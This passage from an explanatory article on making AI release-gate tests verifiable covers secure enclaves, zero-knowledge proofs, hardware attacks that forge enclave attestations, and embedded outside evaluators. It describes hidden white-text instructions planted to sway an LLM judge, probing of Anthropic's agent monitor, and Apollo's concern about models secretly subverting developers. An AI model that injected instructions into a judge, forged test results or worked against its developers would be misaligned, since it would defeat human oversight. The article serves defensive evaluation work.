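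The last stage would expose a mismatch like the one with Llama 4 Maverick even if the developer never published the weights. But it requires the developer to run its public service in enclaves, a much bigger commitment than running one test there.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which didn't support GPUs. It tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions (MMLU), summaries and toxic conversations. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary machine that has the same number of processor cores, and with a GPU that ran the model in higher precision.

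| | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that ratio matches the processor without an enclave. The prices in the table put the enclave at about 48 times the cost of the GPU. If the example gate's 1,000 questions took 500 tokens each, the test would cost about $29 and take more than three days in the enclave, compared with 60 cents and 41 minutes on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from using an ordinary processor. They expected a version with enclave-capable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal testing. NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% is far more encouraging, if it holds for very large models.

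When a two-point difference decides whether a model is released, the enclave has to test the exact version that ships. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and treat the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation, but the two versions' accuracy on MMLU differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because of other differences between the setups.

Another design protects the judge and its instructions as well as the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency applied the same rubric to everyone.

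The agency first publishes a signed list of hashes in a transparency log, covering the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. It later scores each proposal in an enclave, which signs a record of the measurement, the proposal's hash and the output. An appeal board can compare this record with the published list without seeing the rubric. A release gate could score a candidate model's answers the same way to prove which judge model and prompt it used.

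Bicakci also wants the system to look for hidden instructions to the judge, such as white text on a white page, and to log them instead of silently deleting them. Such a log would be useful to reviewers of a release gate, because repeated attempts to sway the judge are evidence about the candidate. The paper does not measure the design's cost or speed. Bicakci acknowledges that an enclave can apply a biased rubric to every proposal and still sign each result correctly. If the agency alone controls the list of approved hashes, it has a conflict of interest, so an independent body should hold the list.

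### Proof by mathematics instead of hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer would publish a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash, run the model on the test, and then prove that those weights produced the answers. The evaluator could check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model again.

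Making the proof takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to translate every step of the model's calculation into equations. Schnabl and colleagues describe a system of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. In April 2026, Bicakci considered the method impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters, and noted that the amount of computation depends heavily on the model's design, the length of the text and how the proof system represents numbers. If proving an answer took 1,000 times as long as generating it, the 41-minute GPU test would take about four weeks.

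Proofs that took less computation wouldn't make a test double-blind either, because the developer needs the questions to make the proof. A zero-knowledge proof protects the weights and shows that the answers are real, but an evaluator would have to treat its questions as exposed after one use. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, could hide the questions as well, but Bicakci judges it impractical for large language models by several orders of magnitude.

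### How attackers break enclaves

Enclaves are practical today, but researchers keep finding ways into them. In two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, the attacker inserts a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks exploit a shortcut in how current chips encrypt memory. If the chip writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. In TEE.fail, the attacker watches for these repetitions and works out secrets from them. In Battering RAM, the attacker makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location and reaches protected data at one address through the other.

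*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that TEE.fail can extract a key that Intel's system uses to certify its attestations. Someone with that key could make an ordinary computer pass for a genuine enclave. Evaluators would then send it their secret questions, and it could sign any score.

In the same paper, the researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. Each chip uses this secret to derive the key that signs its reports. Trask and colleagues recommend rejecting any chip whose firmware is too old, but an attacker with the root secret could presumably sign reports that show the latest version. The attack doesn't directly apply to the Gemini pilot, which used an Intel processor.

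In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers protected data from clues such as how long an operation takes, rather than reading it directly. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites studies of such attacks on both Intel's and AMD's current enclaves.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that AMD has introduced protections against some of the memory attacks, and Bicakci notes that processor updates have partly addressed side channels. The repeated encryption patterns are harder to remove because, according to *TEE Anchor*, that requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel's older enclaves for consumer PCs resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write, but owners of current servers can't add that protection through an update.

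*TEE Anchor* points out that a guarded data centre makes it much harder to insert a device. This helps against outsiders, but at a release gate the evaluator may most need protection from the developer, and some of the largest developers own the data centres where they would run the test. The safest arrangement is a data centre run by a third company with no stake in the release.

Schnabl and colleagues observe that using several kinds of enclave makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three unrelated enclaves. If the gate accepts a score only when all three agree, the chance of a forgery is about 1 in 8,000. But all three hold the weights and the questions, so the chance that at least one leaks them is about 14%.

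### What an independent evaluator adds

Even with an unbreakable enclave, outsiders can't tell whether the developer chose an easy test or how many earlier candidates failed other tests. Finding out takes a person who can investigate inside the company and has no stake in the release.

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials. In March, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Over the summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach.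 They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, states a common worry about such visits in its title and asks how to make sure that the results are useful. An evaluator checking a release gate might spend a month in the developer's office and see only the runs that the developer picks. To produce evidence about the gate, the evaluator would have to choose which runs to inspect, see the failed ones, recompute some scores and publish the result even if it embarrasses the developer.

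Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) names three ways in which the idea could fail: too little access, too few resources, or findings that carry little weight in real decisions. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, proposes that evaluators should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make:

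1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company used it internally.
4. The company would have noticed the reasoning behind such an attempt.

A release gate tests at most the second of these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. When evaluators work from the developer's claims, their report can state which ones held up, whereas a more general review can end in a list of observations that doesn't commit anyone to anything. But evaluators who check only those claims may miss dangers the claims don't cover, so they also need some freedom to look elsewhere.

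An evaluator's independence depends partly on money and contracts. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. They also ask companies to admit several evaluator organisations, give them the same access as senior staff, let them publish, and not retaliate against them. Without protection from retaliation, an evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its findings.

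OpenAI's first arrangements meet some of these conditions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's part comes closest to an outside audit of a release gate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. This kind of test led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work.

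*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which place significant limits on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

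OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit. For a faulty release gate, the delay should be short, because the company may use the gate to approve another model in the meantime. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum accepts a limited period for redactions on grounds such as security and privacy.

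Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. This work takes up the staff's time and exposes trade secrets, though supervising evaluators and making them wait before joining a competitor reduce the risk.

### Which gates justify the expense

Most internal gates don't need an enclave. If one company owns the weights, the questions and the machines, its developers and evaluators don't have to hide anything from each other, and signed records from a separate evaluation service give most of the protection at much lower cost. An enclave could still stop the company's own administrators from altering a test while it runs, but a company worried about this should first remove any access those administrators don't need.

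| Gate | Suitable protection |
|---|---|
| Routine changes to prompts, settings or small models | Ordinary signed records |
| A major release tested on the company's own questions | Signed records, and an outside evaluator who can see every run, including the failures |
| A test with secret questions from a government or another outsider | An enclave in a data centre that neither side controls |
| A test of dangerous abilities that decides whether a frontier model ships | An enclave for the test, and an outside evaluator for the decision |

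An enclave is most clearly worthwhile when the test questions are dangerous or secret. A government institute may have a test of weapons knowledge that it can't show to any company, and without an enclave it may have to either expose the test or not run it.

Contracts and code review are the largest cost, so the second test should be much cheaper than the first. A developer and an evaluator can agree on the code once and reuse it for each new candidate, reviewing only what has changed. They also need to agree on how many tests to allow, because the developer still learns something from each result. The evaluator can enforce this limit itself, since the enclave can't run the test until the evaluator has sent in the questions and approved the code.
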